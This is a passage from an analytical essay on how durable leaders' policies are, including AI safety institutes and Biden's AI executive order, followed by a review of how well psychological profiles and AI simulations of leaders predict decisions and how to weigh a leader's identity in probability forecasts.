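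The phase-out outlasted Merkel. Her successor, Olaf Scholz, kept the last three reactors running three and a half months longer during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, then closed them in April 2023. Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat who had criticised the closures, became chancellor in 2025 with a coalition agreement that did not include a return to nuclear power. By then companies were dismantling the plants, which was a bigger obstacle than the statute. The operators had lost interest years before. In Clean Energy Wire's *Looking back*, written five years after the Fukushima accident, an environmental campaigner on the government's nuclear finance commission said that the operators were happy to get rid of the reactors.

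### Sunak's summit and institute

Neither of Sunak's main AI initiatives needed a new law. One was the first global summit on AI safety, which he announced in June 2023 and held that November at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration there that advanced AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. The other, launched at the summit, was the AI Safety Institute, a government team that tests advanced models. It grew out of a task force to which he had already given £100 million.

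Rishi Sunak did more for the 2023 AI Safety Summit than a host usually does. He met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023, appointed a representative to negotiate with other governments, and interviewed Elon Musk on stage after the summit. He also insisted on inviting China. Liz Truss, who had beaten him in the 2022 Conservative leadership contest and preceded him as prime minister, wrote to him in October 2023 asking him to withdraw the invitation. She would clearly have excluded China, but she might still have held a summit, since ChatGPT had made AI a concern for governments.

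After Labour won the July 2024 election, Keir Starmer's government shelved the Edinburgh supercomputer but kept the AI Safety Institute and its staff. Jade Leung, one of the institute's senior researchers, later became Starmer's adviser on AI. Cutting the supercomputer saved a large sum immediately, whereas closing the institute would have saved far less and lost the government experts it could not easily replace.

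The government changed the institute's name and emphasis instead. On 14 February 2025, at a security conference in Munich, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. His department, DSIT (2025), added in a press release that the institute would not concentrate on freedom of speech. In the same release, Anthropic promised to keep working with the institute.

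Critics thought the change went beyond presentation. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* pointed to a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, and took it as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence and national security. However, most of the risks Kyle listed had been part of the AI Safety Institute's work under Sunak. "Security" was also an easier word to use with the new American administration, which had taken office less than a month earlier and disliked talk of AI safety. That may have influenced the choice of name, though Kyle gave no such reason.

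Later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi moved away from the focus on AI safety at Sunak's summit. The Paris organisers called theirs an "action" summit and gave much more time to investment and public services, and in February 2025 both Britain and the United States refused to sign its declaration. The international scientific report on AI safety that governments commissioned at Bletchley has continued. Sunak's other initiative, the AI Safety Institute, has permanent staff and has kept closer to its original purpose than the summits have.

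### Biden's executive order

Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave federal agencies dozens of tasks. Days later, the United States founded an AI Safety Institute, in the same week as Britain. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal it, so another Republican president would probably have revoked it too, though perhaps not on the first day.

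The revocation did not undo the measures agencies had already taken. Three days later Trump ordered officials to review them one by one, and the results varied widely.

| Part of Biden's policy | What happened under Trump |
|---|---|
| Developers of the largest models must report their safety tests to the government | Ended. BIS had proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 but never finished it |
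| Each agency must have a chief AI officer | Kept in new White House guidance of April 2025 |
| Agencies must take precautions with AI that affects people's rights or safety | Kept in a simpler form for "high-impact" uses |
| A pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academic researchers computing power and data | Continued. A House committee voted 29–0 in June 2026 to put the resource into law |
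| The AI Safety Institute | Kept, but with a different name and mission |

The reporting requirement burdened AI companies more directly than any other part of the order. It relied on Biden's new use of a defence production law, and it ended as soon as his successor objected. The measures that survived mainly helped agencies or researchers do what they already wanted to do. Chief AI officers were also useful to an administration that wanted agencies to adopt AI faster.

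The Commerce Department had set up the institute within its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so the institute did not depend on the order. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Stanciuc reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026) that the centre's emphasis moved from safety towards standards and innovation, and that a new executive order asked developers to submit their models for voluntary review.

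By November 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and was much weaker. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and since then the head of NIST had also served as acting director. The centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

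Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics feared that the White House would soften the findings to please technology companies. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more influence and money. Either is possible, but outsiders can't judge the quality of unpublished tests. The White House has also kept secret its own voluntary framework for testing models, which it finished in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

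Congress has helped to keep the centre open but has given it little money. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Senate Appropriations Committee reported that lawmakers had rejected the administration's proposal to cut $150 million from NIST and had given the agency $1.847 billion. The centre received at most $10 million of this, or about half of one per cent. The Associated Press reported that this was about an eighth of the British institute's budget, although nearly all the leading Western AI companies are American.

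A bill by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte would establish the centre by statute. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee approved it unanimously in June, with $20 million a year until 2032. Obernolte called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money. The centre therefore has supporters in both parties and in the industry it tests, but it does not yet have a permanent director or a larger budget.

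### What made decisions last

The table compares the four leaders' decisions on the features most likely to protect a policy. It lists Merkel's extension and reversal separately because their outcomes differed so much.

| Decision | Statute | Money and staff | Who would lose from its end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan's missile defence | None until 1999 | About $30 billion; its own organisation from 1984 | Contractors, military researchers, many Republicans | Survived with a much smaller aim |
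| Merkel's extension, 2010 | Yes | None of its own | Energy companies | Reversed within months |
| Merkel's phase-out, 2011 | Yes | Compensation for companies | Greens and a large anti-nuclear public | Completed in 2023 |
| Sunak's institute | None | About $80 million a year; specialist staff | Security officials, AI researchers, some AI companies | Survived with a new name and emphasis |
| Biden's order | None | Mostly existing agency staff and budgets | Few organised groups as a whole; agencies and researchers for some parts | Revoked, though several parts survived |

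The two German laws show that passing a statute isn't enough to make a decision last. The same parliament passed both under the same chancellor, less than a year apart. The extension was unpopular and mainly benefited four energy companies, so the government abandoned it after it started losing votes over it. The phase-out had the support of almost every party, and no later government assembled a majority to repeal it. A statute does slow a new leader down, which matters most when opinion is closely divided.

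Funding protects a leader's decisions less than it appears to, because legislatures vote on it every year. Congress cut SDI's funds while Reagan was still president. Staff are harder to remove, or at least harder to replace. The British and American institutes and the SDI organisation all survived a change of governing party, although none had a founding statute. But a new leader who controls such a body can change what it does, so that it keeps a capacity, such as the ability to test AI models, but loses its original purpose. Even the capacity can decline if the government loses directors and withholds results, as happened at the American centre.

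Support from people who benefit fits the cases best. The parts of Biden's order that universities and agencies valued outlasted the part that mainly imposed a duty on companies. The AI Diffusion Rule, which had strong opponents in industry and few defenders, also lost its force soon after Biden left. Physical change can protect a policy even after its supporters lose power, since a chancellor who can repeal a closure date still cannot easily restart a dismantled reactor.

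These are four well-known decisions, chosen because each had a close connection with one leader, so they can suggest a pattern but not prove one. Decisions that disappeared without trace seldom become well known. With so few cases, some explanation will often fit by luck. Suppose that two of four decisions last, and that each of four possible causes (statute, money, staff and supporters) is present or absent in each case at random, like the toss of a coin. The chance that a particular cause is present in exactly the two decisions that last is (½)⁴, or 1 in 16. Then

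chance that at least one of the four causes fits perfectly = 1 − (15/16)⁴ ≈ 23%.

The causes are also not independent. A leader whose policy is popular can more easily get a statute and a budget for it, so the statute and budget may accompany durability without causing it. Survival is also hard to define. Reagan's and Biden's policies both lasted if judged only by their organisations, but mostly failed if judged by their aims.

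Obernolte's bill could provide a clearer test. If it passed while Trump was still president, the American centre would gain a basis in statute under the same president, with much the same staff and supporters. If the centre then appointed a permanent director and resumed publishing its results, that would be some evidence that legal status matters. If it did neither, the president's attitude would look more important than the law.

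## How well psychological profiles have predicted leaders' decisions

If a president's attitude can decide what happens to a policy, knowing that attitude in advance would help. Governments can rarely examine a foreign leader in person, so they rely on *at-a-distance assessment*, which measures a leader's traits from speeches, interviews and biography.

American officials have commissioned psychological profiles of leaders since the Second World War, so there is a record to check. A statement should count as a forecast only if the analyst wrote it before the event and events could have proved it wrong. Several famous successes look weaker by this standard.

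### Clinical biographies

The oldest method explains a leader's behaviour by his life history, much as a psychiatrist might explain a patient's. In 1943 the psychoanalyst Walter Langer wrote *A Psychological Analysis of Adolph Hitler* for the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's wartime predecessor. The report described Hitler as he saw himself, as the German public knew him and as his associates knew him. It then offered a psychological explanation and ended with four pages on what Hitler might do next.

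Langer had interviewed people who knew Hitler, but he called his material "extremely scant and spotty". He filled the gaps with his experience of similar patients, and admitted that this was not entirely satisfactory as science. Some of his interpretations are impossible to test. For example, he thought Hitler put gigantic pillars on his buildings to compensate for impotence, but an analyst could have explained a preference for small pillars just as easily.

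FindLaw's *A Review of The Psychological Assessment of Political Leaders* credits the Hitler report with setting the pattern for decades of profiles, a carefully researched biography interspersed with psychological observations. Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist who founded the CIA's centre for studying leaders' personalities, worked in this tradition with much better material. His *Personality Profiles in Support of the Camp David Summit* (1979) explains how his team combined secret reports with published biographies and sent questions to officials abroad to fill gaps. Post especially valued interviews with people who had dealt with the leader, because official reports tended to cover the politics of a meeting but not how the leader argued and bargained.

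Profiles take a long time to produce, and events can make them irrelevant by the time they appear. In April 1977 Jimmy Carter read a profile of the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, on a Friday and asked for one by Monday of Shimon Peres, whom nearly everyone expected to become Israel's next prime minister. Post's team was still drafting it when Menachem Begin won the election. Tsao (2021), in *Psychiatrists, Professors, Patriots*, recalls that Post once fought for a long time to publish an assessment of a major leader, which appeared on the day the leader died.

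### Leadership trait analysis

In 1978 Post's team noticed that Sadat was saying "I" much more often, which they took as a sign of growing self-importance. The political scientist Margaret Hermann developed this sort of observation into a method, *leadership trait analysis*, which other researchers can repeat. It has four steps:

1. Collect at least 50 of the leader's answers in interviews, each of 100 words or more, from different years and on different subjects. Interviews are better than speeches, which staff usually write.
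2. For each trait, mark the words or phrases that indicate a high or low level of it.
3. Divide the number of high indicators by the total number of indicators, which gives a score between 0 and 1.
4. Compare the score with those of other leaders. Researchers usually call it high or low if it is more than one standard deviation from the average.

Coders once marked interviews and speeches by hand. Software that Hermann and colleagues credit to Michael Young now helps assess leaders from this material. The averages in the table come from a widely used reference group of 284 leaders.

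| Trait | What raises the score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in own ability to control events | Verbs in which the leader's side plans or starts an action | 0.35 |
| Need for power | Verbs in which the leader's side tries to control or impress others | 0.26 |
| Conceptual complexity | Words like "possibly" instead of "absolutely" | 0.59 |
| Self-confidence | "I", "me" and "my" where the speaker takes charge or receives praise | 0.36 |
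| Task focus | Words about solving problems, not about feelings and loyalty | 0.63 |
| Distrust of others | Doubt or suspicion about people outside the leader's group | 0.13 |
| In-group bias | Praise for the leader's own group, or stress on its strength and identity | 0.15 |

The first two traits show whether a leader is likely to challenge constraints. Complexity and self-confidence together indicate how open the leader is to information.

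Here is an invented answer from a president whose country is short of imported magnets: "Our rivals have blocked our imports and threatened our factories, although they sometimes support us at the United Nations. We have criticised their decision, but we have promised them talks. Perhaps they will listen. I am absolutely certain that we are right."

To score its conceptual complexity, a coder would count "sometimes" and "perhaps" as signs of nuance and "absolutely" and "certain" as signs of the opposite. Then

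conceptual complexity = 2 ÷ (2 + 2) = 0.50.

The standard deviation in the reference group is about 0.06, so this score is 1.5 standard deviations below the average. The president seems to think in unusually simple terms.

Four marked words are too few to score a leader reliably. If each marked word were an independent draw, the typical sampling error for an average leader would be √(0.59 × 0.41 ÷ 4), or about 0.25, which is four times the normal difference between leaders. Reducing the error to 0.03 takes about 270 marked words, which is why the method needs so many answers.

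### Operational code analysis

*Operational code analysis* measures beliefs about politics. Nathan Leites, a researcher at RAND, introduced the idea around 1950 to explain how Soviet leaders thought. In 1969 the political scientist Alexander George turned it into ten questions, such as whether the political world is friendly or hostile and what kind of action works best in it. In 1998 Stephen Walker and two colleagues published a way to answer them by coding verbs.

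The coder finds each verb that describes an action towards someone, notes whether the leader's side or somebody else is acting, and places the verb on a scale:

| Punish | Threaten | Oppose | Support | Promise | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 | +3 |

In the invented answer, the rivals "blocked" (−3), "threatened" (−2) and "support" (+1), while the president's side "criticised" (−1) and "promised" (+2). The coder ignores "listen" and "am" because they are not actions towards anyone. The simplest scores use only whether each verb is positive or negative:

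- view of the political world = positive share of others' verbs − negative share = 1/3 − 2/3 = −0.33
- own approach = positive share of own verbs − negative share = 1/2 − 1/2 = 0
- belief in own control = own verbs ÷ all verbs = 2/5 = 0.40

World leaders in one commonly used reference group average about +0.30 on the first score, with a standard deviation of about 0.29. This president therefore seems to see a much more hostile world than most leaders. Other versions use the full scale to measure how intense the hostility is.

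The rivals really had blocked the imports, and any president would use hostile verbs to describe that, so the score may measure the situation more than the person. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing leaders who face the same dispute, or by using statements from before it began. They can't be sure that leaders mean what they say in public, although a leader who always exaggerates in the same way may still be predictable.

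*The Psychological Assessment of Political Leaders* (Post, 2003) includes work by both clinicians and researchers who count leaders' words, with profiles of Saddam Hussein and Bill Clinton. The best-known forecasts, however, come from clinical and biographical studies.

### Hitler's death

Langer listed eight ways in which Hitler's career might end. He gave no probabilities, but he did say which endings he thought more likely.

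| Ending | Langer's view in 1943 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Natural death | Remote possibility | No |
| Escape to a neutral country | Extremely unlikely | No |
| Death in battle | Real possibility | No |
| Assassination | Possible | Officers tried in July 1944 and failed |
| Insanity | Possible, but less so with age | No clear collapse |
| Military revolt | Unlikely | The same officers tried to seize power |
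| Capture | Most unlikely | No |
| Suicide | Most plausible | Yes, on 30 April 1945 |

The prediction was a real success, because Langer wrote the list about two years before Hitler died and events could easily have proved him wrong. But it is now remembered as more precise than it was. The CIA's museum page, *A Psychological Analysis of Adolph Hitler by Walter Langer*, credits him with predicting suicide "just before the German surrender", although he gave no such date.

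Langer was less accurate about the details. He expected Hitler to stage "the most dramatic and effective death scene" he could think of, but Hitler shot himself in a private room in his Berlin bunker. Langer also thought Hitler would probably seek comfort in his mountain retreat, the Eagle's Nest, and might even lock himself in. He correctly predicted that Hitler would appear in public less often and fight for as long as he could.

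It is unclear how much psychoanalysis contributed to Langer's forecast that Hitler would most likely kill himself. Langer knew that Hitler had often threatened suicide and was terrified of being humiliated in defeat. Someone who knew this, but had no theory about Hitler's childhood, could have made the same forecast.

### Sadat and Begin

Before hosting Sadat and Begin at Camp David, Carter visited the CIA in August 1978 and said he wanted to be "steeped in the personalities" of the two men. On 24 August, 12 days before the summit began, the agency's director sent him brief profiles (Turner, 1978, *Personality Profiles of Sadat and Begin*).

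An earlier profile of Sadat, from April 1977, fits his later decisions well. Post's team wrote that he saw himself as a grand strategist and would make tactical concessions if he thought he would achieve his larger goals, and that his self-confidence let him take bold initiatives, often against his advisers' objections. That November he became the first Arab leader to make an official visit to Israel, and his foreign minister resigned in protest. The team had not predicted the visit, but their profile made it less surprising.

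The July 1977 profile of Begin, reprinted in CIA's *President Carter and the Role of Intelligence in the Camp David Accords* (2013), was a mixed guide to his later decisions. According to the profile, he opposed withdrawing from the West Bank, and he never withdrew from it. He had also left open the possibility of "minor concessions" in the Sinai, which Israel had captured from Egypt in 1967. In the peace treaty of March 1979, he made the largest concession of his career, agreeing to return all of the Sinai and remove the Israeli settlements there. The profile described Begin's position in 1977 and was not a forecast, but nothing in that description pointed to a concession of this size.

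After the Camp David summit, Carter said of the CIA's profiles of Begin and Sadat, "I wouldn't change a word." He had just spent 13 days with both men, so his opinion is good evidence that the profiles described them accurately, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have used the profiles to predict what they would sign.

A profile can also seem accurate because it is vague. Post mentions a CIA study of René Barrientos, the president of Bolivia. According to the study, his need to prove his manhood meant that he would "likely burn himself out before his time." Barrientos died soon afterwards when he flew his helicopter into a power line. Post tells the story as a joke, but the prediction would also have fitted a heart attack, a coup or an early resignation.

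### Saddam Hussein and Kuwait

In December 1990 Post told a committee of Congress what to expect from Saddam Hussein, who had invaded Kuwait that August. The United Nations had authorised force if Iraq did not leave by 15 January. In *Explaining Saddam*, Post (1990) described Saddam as "a judicious political calculator" who had often reversed course when he saw that he had miscalculated. Post rejected the popular idea that Saddam was a madman.

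| What Post said | Could events prove it wrong? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Saddam puts survival first and has no wish to be a martyr | Yes | He kept power until 2003, then hid, and American soldiers captured him alive |
| He will leave Kuwait only if he believes he can keep his power and dignity | Hardly, because nobody can observe the belief | He stayed past the deadline, and war began |
| If he feels cornered, he can use any weapon he has | No, because "can" covers both outcomes | Iraq fired missiles at Israel and burned oil wells but did not use chemical weapons |
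| He will return stronger unless others contain him | Only if they failed to contain him | Sanctions and inspections followed |

Congress most needed to know whether Saddam would withdraw from Kuwait. Post's profile was compatible with either outcome, because it described both a habit of reversing course and a pride that could keep him there. Post gave no probability, so neither outcome could count against him. His emphasis on Saddam's pragmatism does seem to point towards withdrawal, provided the threat of force was credible and Saddam had a dignified way out.

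About a week after the war began, a Los Angeles Times article (1991) discussed how Saddam Hussein, a "revolutionary pragmatist", could persist against such overwhelming force. Plausible explanations include his narrow experience of the world and his frightened advisers. Post had mentioned both in December, but they became important only after the outcome was known, so they don't count as a forecast.

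Shaw's *Saddam Hussein* (2003) used content analysis of Saddam's statements from the 1990 crisis to address questions about Iraq's weapons that were pivotal to the 2003 decision to go to war. This method is easier to repeat than a clinical biography. But the article appeared in September 2003, about six months after the invasion, so it can't count as a forecast either.

Post's testimony still had some value, because a profile can correct a bad assumption about a leader even if it can't predict the leader's next decision. The Soviet official Yevgeny Primakov and others believed that Saddam would choose a martyr's death over surrender. Post disagreed, and Saddam's later conduct supports him.

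### Aristide and Nixon

The CIA's profile of Jean-Bertrand Aristide, Haiti's elected president, shows the risk of relying on evidence from a leader's enemies. The Haitian army overthrew Aristide in September 1991, and the CIA compiled the profile in 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). On 20 October 1993, while Bill Clinton was trying to restore Aristide to office, the CIA analyst Brian Latell briefed senators on the profile behind closed doors. Much of it was in the news within a day.

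Latell reportedly said Aristide had stayed in a Canadian psychiatric hospital in 1980. According to an account in The New York Review of Books, Latell also predicted that if Aristide returned, "he will rule with violence." Many of the charges came at least partly from the officers who had overthrown Aristide. They had given American diplomats bottles of prescription drugs that they claimed to have found in his bedroom.

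Aristide denied ever having been in a psychiatric hospital, and The Miami Herald later reported that the hospital had no record of him. A former CIA officer quoted in a Los Angeles Times commentary (1993) described the CIA's file on him as an attempt to read a man's character from public material. During the U.S. Senate debate *Haiti* (1994), a senator accused the CIA of passing on untruths as facts.

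American troops restored Aristide to power in October 1994. He dissolved the army and handed over power on time in 1996, and there was much less political violence than under military rule. During his second term, from 2001 to 2004, armed supporters attacked his opponents. Latell's reported forecast had no date and no threshold for how much violence would count, so his defenders can cite the second term when critics cite the first.

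The political scientist James David Barber predicted Richard Nixon's behavior more accurately. In *The Presidential Character* (1972), he sorted presidents by how much energy they put into the job and whether they enjoyed it. He classed Nixon as "active-negative", meaning driven but joyless, along with Woodrow Wilson, Herbert Hoover and Lyndon Johnson. Barber warned that when such presidents feel threatened, they cling to a failing course until it ruins them. Nixon resigned in August 1974 after a long fight to keep his tape recordings from the Watergate investigators.

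Barber made his warning in advance, and Nixon could have proved it wrong by governing calmly for eight years. But Barber's earlier examples mostly involved stubbornness over public policy, such as Johnson's war in Vietnam, and Nixon was often flexible on policy. He visited communist China and imposed wage and price controls, though he had long opposed both. Career incentives are also a simple explanation for the cover-up, since the tapes could cost Nixon his office. Barber's scheme was less successful with other presidents. He put Carter in the "active-positive" type, which he considered the healthiest, so the scheme gave readers little warning of Carter's troubled term.

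### Testing scores against later decisions

Individual cases can't show whether profiling works, because people remember the successes. A proper test would score many leaders' traits before they make their decisions, forecast the decisions from those scores, and compare the forecasts' accuracy with that of a simple alternative. Breuning noted that few studies use trait profiles even to explain decisions, so tests like this are scarce.

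The psychologist David Winter scored the motives in American presidents' inaugural addresses and found that presidents whose addresses contained more images of power were more likely to lead the country into war. The addresses came before the wars, so the wars can't have influenced the wording. But Winter studied only a few dozen presidents, and he did so after their wars had happened. A dangerous international situation may also have led to both the power imagery and the war.

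The simple alternative matters because most leaders do nothing dramatic in most years. Suppose leaders start armed disputes in 20 of 200 years, and a profiling method warns of a dispute in 40 of the 200 years and is right about 12.

| | Dispute | No dispute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| No warning | 8 | 152 | 160 |

The method is right in 164 of 200 years (12 + 152), or 82%. Someone who never predicts a dispute would be right 90% of the time. The method's warnings are still informative, because disputes follow 30% of them and happen in only 5% of the other years. Reporting only accuracy can therefore make a useless method look better than a useful one. A study can avoid this problem by reporting probabilities and comparing them with the base rate of 10%.

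The psychologist Philip Tetlock set the best benchmark for political forecasts in general. Starting in the 1980s, he collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts, who gave probabilities for outcomes such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts did little better than they would have by giving every outcome an equal chance. They did worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Outcomes they called impossible happened about 15% of the time.

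In Tetlock's research, experts who explained most things with one big idea made worse predictions than those who combined several. Profilers can easily make this mistake by treating a theory of a leader's character as the one big idea. Many of Tetlock's questions were about economies and governments rather than one person's choice, so his results don't show that profiling fails. But they give little reason to trust a confident expert who has never tracked how often their predictions were right.

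Tetlock also found that some people forecast well. Between 2011 and 2015 he helped run a team in a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. The best 2% of his volunteers in one year, whom he called superforecasters, generally had accurate Brier scores the next year too. They tended to start from how often similar events had happened, then adjust their estimates in small steps as news arrived. A profile would be worth having if it made people like these more accurate. Beating a guess by someone who knows nothing about the country would be much too easy a test.

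### Chatbots that imitate leaders

Language models can produce a profile in minutes and then answer questions in the leader's voice. The CIA spent about two years developing a tool that lets its analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article. The agency does not seem to have published any test of how often the virtual leaders make the same decisions as the real ones. Models have improved greatly since the article appeared, so a current version would probably imitate a leader more convincingly, but it wouldn't necessarily predict the leader's decisions better.

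In 2024 researchers led by Joon Sung Park at Stanford University built AI versions of about 1,000 ordinary Americans from two-hour interviews. The AI versions predicted participants' answers to a social survey about 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This accuracy may not extend to leaders' decisions, because the participants spoke freely about their lives and the survey asked mainly about attitudes and facts. Few presidents would give such an interview to a foreign intelligence agency, and their decisions also depend on what advisers and rivals do.

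Testing a simulated leader on past decisions is misleading because the model's training data may include the outcomes. For example, a model trained on text from late 2025 might recall, rather than predict, that Donald Trump let Nvidia's H20 chip back into China that July. A fair test would use a model whose training data ended before the decision, keep later news from it and record its forecast in advance. Trump's December 2025 approval of H200 sales to China would have been a good test for a model with training data up to that autumn.

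The test should also include a second simulated president. Researchers could give the same model the same facts and ask it what Nikki Haley or an unnamed Republican president would do. If those answers matched Trump's actual decisions as well as the simulated Trump's answers did, imitating his personality would have added nothing to the forecast. This would be a version of Greenstein's test for actor dispensability, but its reliability would depend on how accurately the model simulates the other presidents.

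A model also learns mostly from what leaders say in public, which can differ from what their governments do. On 16 November 2026, the day BIS released its rule on rented chips, Trump was still describing the dispute as undecided, so even a perfect imitation of his remarks would have been a poor guide to his government's policy that day.

### Reading emotions from faces

Some researchers hope to rely less on leaders' words by studying their faces and voices. In *Multimodal AI-based visualization of strategic leaders' emotional dynamics*, Meng (2025) analysed Trump's announcement of a 125% tariff on Chinese goods by combining his facial movements, tone of voice and choice of words. Meng treated signs such as blinking, compressed lips and a tense jaw as indicators of a coming "strategy leap". The paper also proposes a system governments could use to spot a leader's emotional weak points and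 time their interventions.

The analysis centres on a single event whose outcome Meng already knew. To show that a tense jaw predicts a tariff, a researcher would also need to check for speeches in which Trump tensed his jaw and did nothing, and speeches in which he looked relaxed before raising tariffs. Without that comparison, the facial signs may just be how he usually looks when giving a speech. Even a strong link might not help much, because leaders often announce decisions they have already made.

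During the Gulf crisis, Time magazine reported that Saddam Hussein was blinking up to 40 times a minute in a television interview, compared with 20 to 25 the previous June. A consultant who trained salespeople to handle stress told the magazine that this "may be a sign of a mental breakdown," according to the Los Angeles Times' *So Many Experts, So Little to Say on Hussein's Brain*. The newspaper pointed out that the magazine had not counted how often President Bush blinked. Saddam stayed in power for another 12 years.

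### Profiles as advice for negotiators

Defenders of profiling can reply that these tests don't measure what it is meant to do. Post wrote that most leaders' decisions have several causes, and that personality matters most when leaders from different cultures negotiate without a fixed structure. A negotiator can use a profile to decide how to present an offer, which insults to avoid and when to change the subject, without needing to predict whether the other side will sign.

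Camp David is the best example in support of this defence. Post's team told Carter that Sadat hated detail and Begin insisted on legal precision, and wrote a separate paper on what this meant for negotiations. Henry Kissinger had already found that appealing to Sadat's long-term goals could break a deadlock over technical points. At a CIA dinner that spring, one senior official had said that the two leaders should never be in the same room. After some angry early meetings, Carter kept them mostly apart and carried drafts between their cabins.

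Carter may have done so because of the profiles, or because he had just watched Begin and Sadat argue. Both countries also had strong reasons to agree, since Egypt wanted the Sinai back and Israel wanted its most powerful Arab neighbour out of any future war. We can't tell from one successful summit which of these causes mattered. Governments could test profiles better if negotiators recorded beforehand which advice they planned to follow and what response they expected. Advice that turned out badly would then count against the profile.

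It is probably easier to learn how a leader bargains than to forecast what they will decide. Nvidia couldn't have predicted from Trump's earlier deal-making over TikTok whether he would allow H20 sales again, but Jensen Huang could have used it to prepare to bargain over the government's share of the revenue.

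## How to use knowledge of the leader in a forecast

Jensen Huang knew which president he would be bargaining with, but a forecaster often has to predict a policy before anyone knows who will hold office. The probability of the policy is then a sum over all the possible leaders:

P(policy) = sum of [P(leader holds office) × P(policy under that leader)]

### How much the winner's name is worth

Suppose two candidates are equally likely to win an election. One would have a 70% chance of imposing a certain export control, and the other a 40% chance. The overall probability of the export control is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%.

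The *Brier score* shows how much a forecaster would gain from knowing the winner. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a probability *p* can expect a score of *p* × (1 − *p*). Then

- expected score without knowing the winner = 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475
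- expected score knowing the winner = 0.5 × (0.7 × 0.3) + 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.225

Knowing who wins improves the score by 0.0225, so the winner's identity accounts for only about 9% of the variance in the outcome. Most of the uncertainty is about what either candidate would do once in office.

If the probabilities are 90% and 10% instead, the expected score falls from 0.25 to 0.09, and identity accounts for 64% of the variance. That share is seven times as large as before, although the gap between the candidates is less than three times as wide, because the improvement depends on the square of the gap. Knowing the winner therefore improves a forecast a lot when the candidates are far apart, but only a little when they differ moderately. Wide gaps are most likely under Byman and Pollack's conditions, such as concentrated power and conflicting pressures. These conditions fit a chip licence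 much better than a statute.

Exaggerating the gap between candidates can be worse than ignoring it. Suppose the true probabilities are 70% under one candidate and 40% under the other, but a forecaster who has read a vivid profile of each believes they are 90% and 10%. That forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.29, worse than the 0.2475 of someone who ignored the candidates and said 55% for both.

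A leader's name can improve a forecast even when the leader makes no difference to policy. In the earlier invented example based on Jervis's argument, 74% of hawks and 26% of doves imposed technology controls, although every loser would have done the same as the winner. Knowing only the winner's name would still improve a forecaster's expected score from 0.25 to about 0.19, but the name would add nothing if the forecaster already knew whether relations with the rival were tense. Forecasters should start with the circumstances and adjust for the leader only where different people would choose differently in those circumstances.

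### The record on chips and legislation

Forecasters have rarely published separate probabilities for different leaders, so their record on AI policy can't show how much knowing the leader helped. Their results have depended heavily on each question's wording and deadline.

Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 November 2023, will the US impose new export restrictions* (2023) was about Nvidia's A800 chip. Its 51 participants gave a final forecast of 10%, and the answer was No. The Biden administration had announced a rule covering the A800 on 17 October and told Nvidia a few days later to comply immediately, but the question counted a restriction only once a published rule took effect, which happened on 17 November. Anyone who had correctly predicted tighter controls would have lost points because the rule took effect a week after the deadline.

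Manifold's *Will Trump broadly maintain the January 2025 AI diffusion export controls?* (2025), a play-money market, was worded more loosely. Its creator resolved it as No in August 2025 because the Commerce Department had stopped enforcing the rule. If a No had required formal repeal, the answer would still have been Yes.

At one point, Manifold traders also gave a 47% chance that Nvidia would be allowed to sell Blackwell chips directly to China before May 2026. Trump excluded those chips when he approved the H200 in December 2025. A similar Metaculus question, *Will any NVIDIA GPUs better than the H200 be allowed to be exported*, had a deadline of 14 March 2026 and also resolved No. The reported opposition of Rubio, Greer and Lutnick was a good reason to forecast a lower chance of approval, though a forecaster who thought of Trump mainly as a dealmaker could easily have expected him to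 approve Blackwell too.

Five months after Trump approved the H200 chip for sale to China, it was still uncertain whether any would arrive, because Beijing was blocking purchases. On 19 May 2026, the implied chance that an H200 would reach mainland China before 2027 rose from 7% to 79% on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money. Octagon AI (2026), an automated market analysis service, found no news that day to explain the jump. Fewer than 7,000 contracts had changed hands by late May, so a few traders may have moved the price. The higher price was still closer to the truth, since ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly received 10,000 chips each by August. Further study of Trump's character would have added little to a forecast in May, because he had already made his decision and the uncertainty was about Chinese officials.

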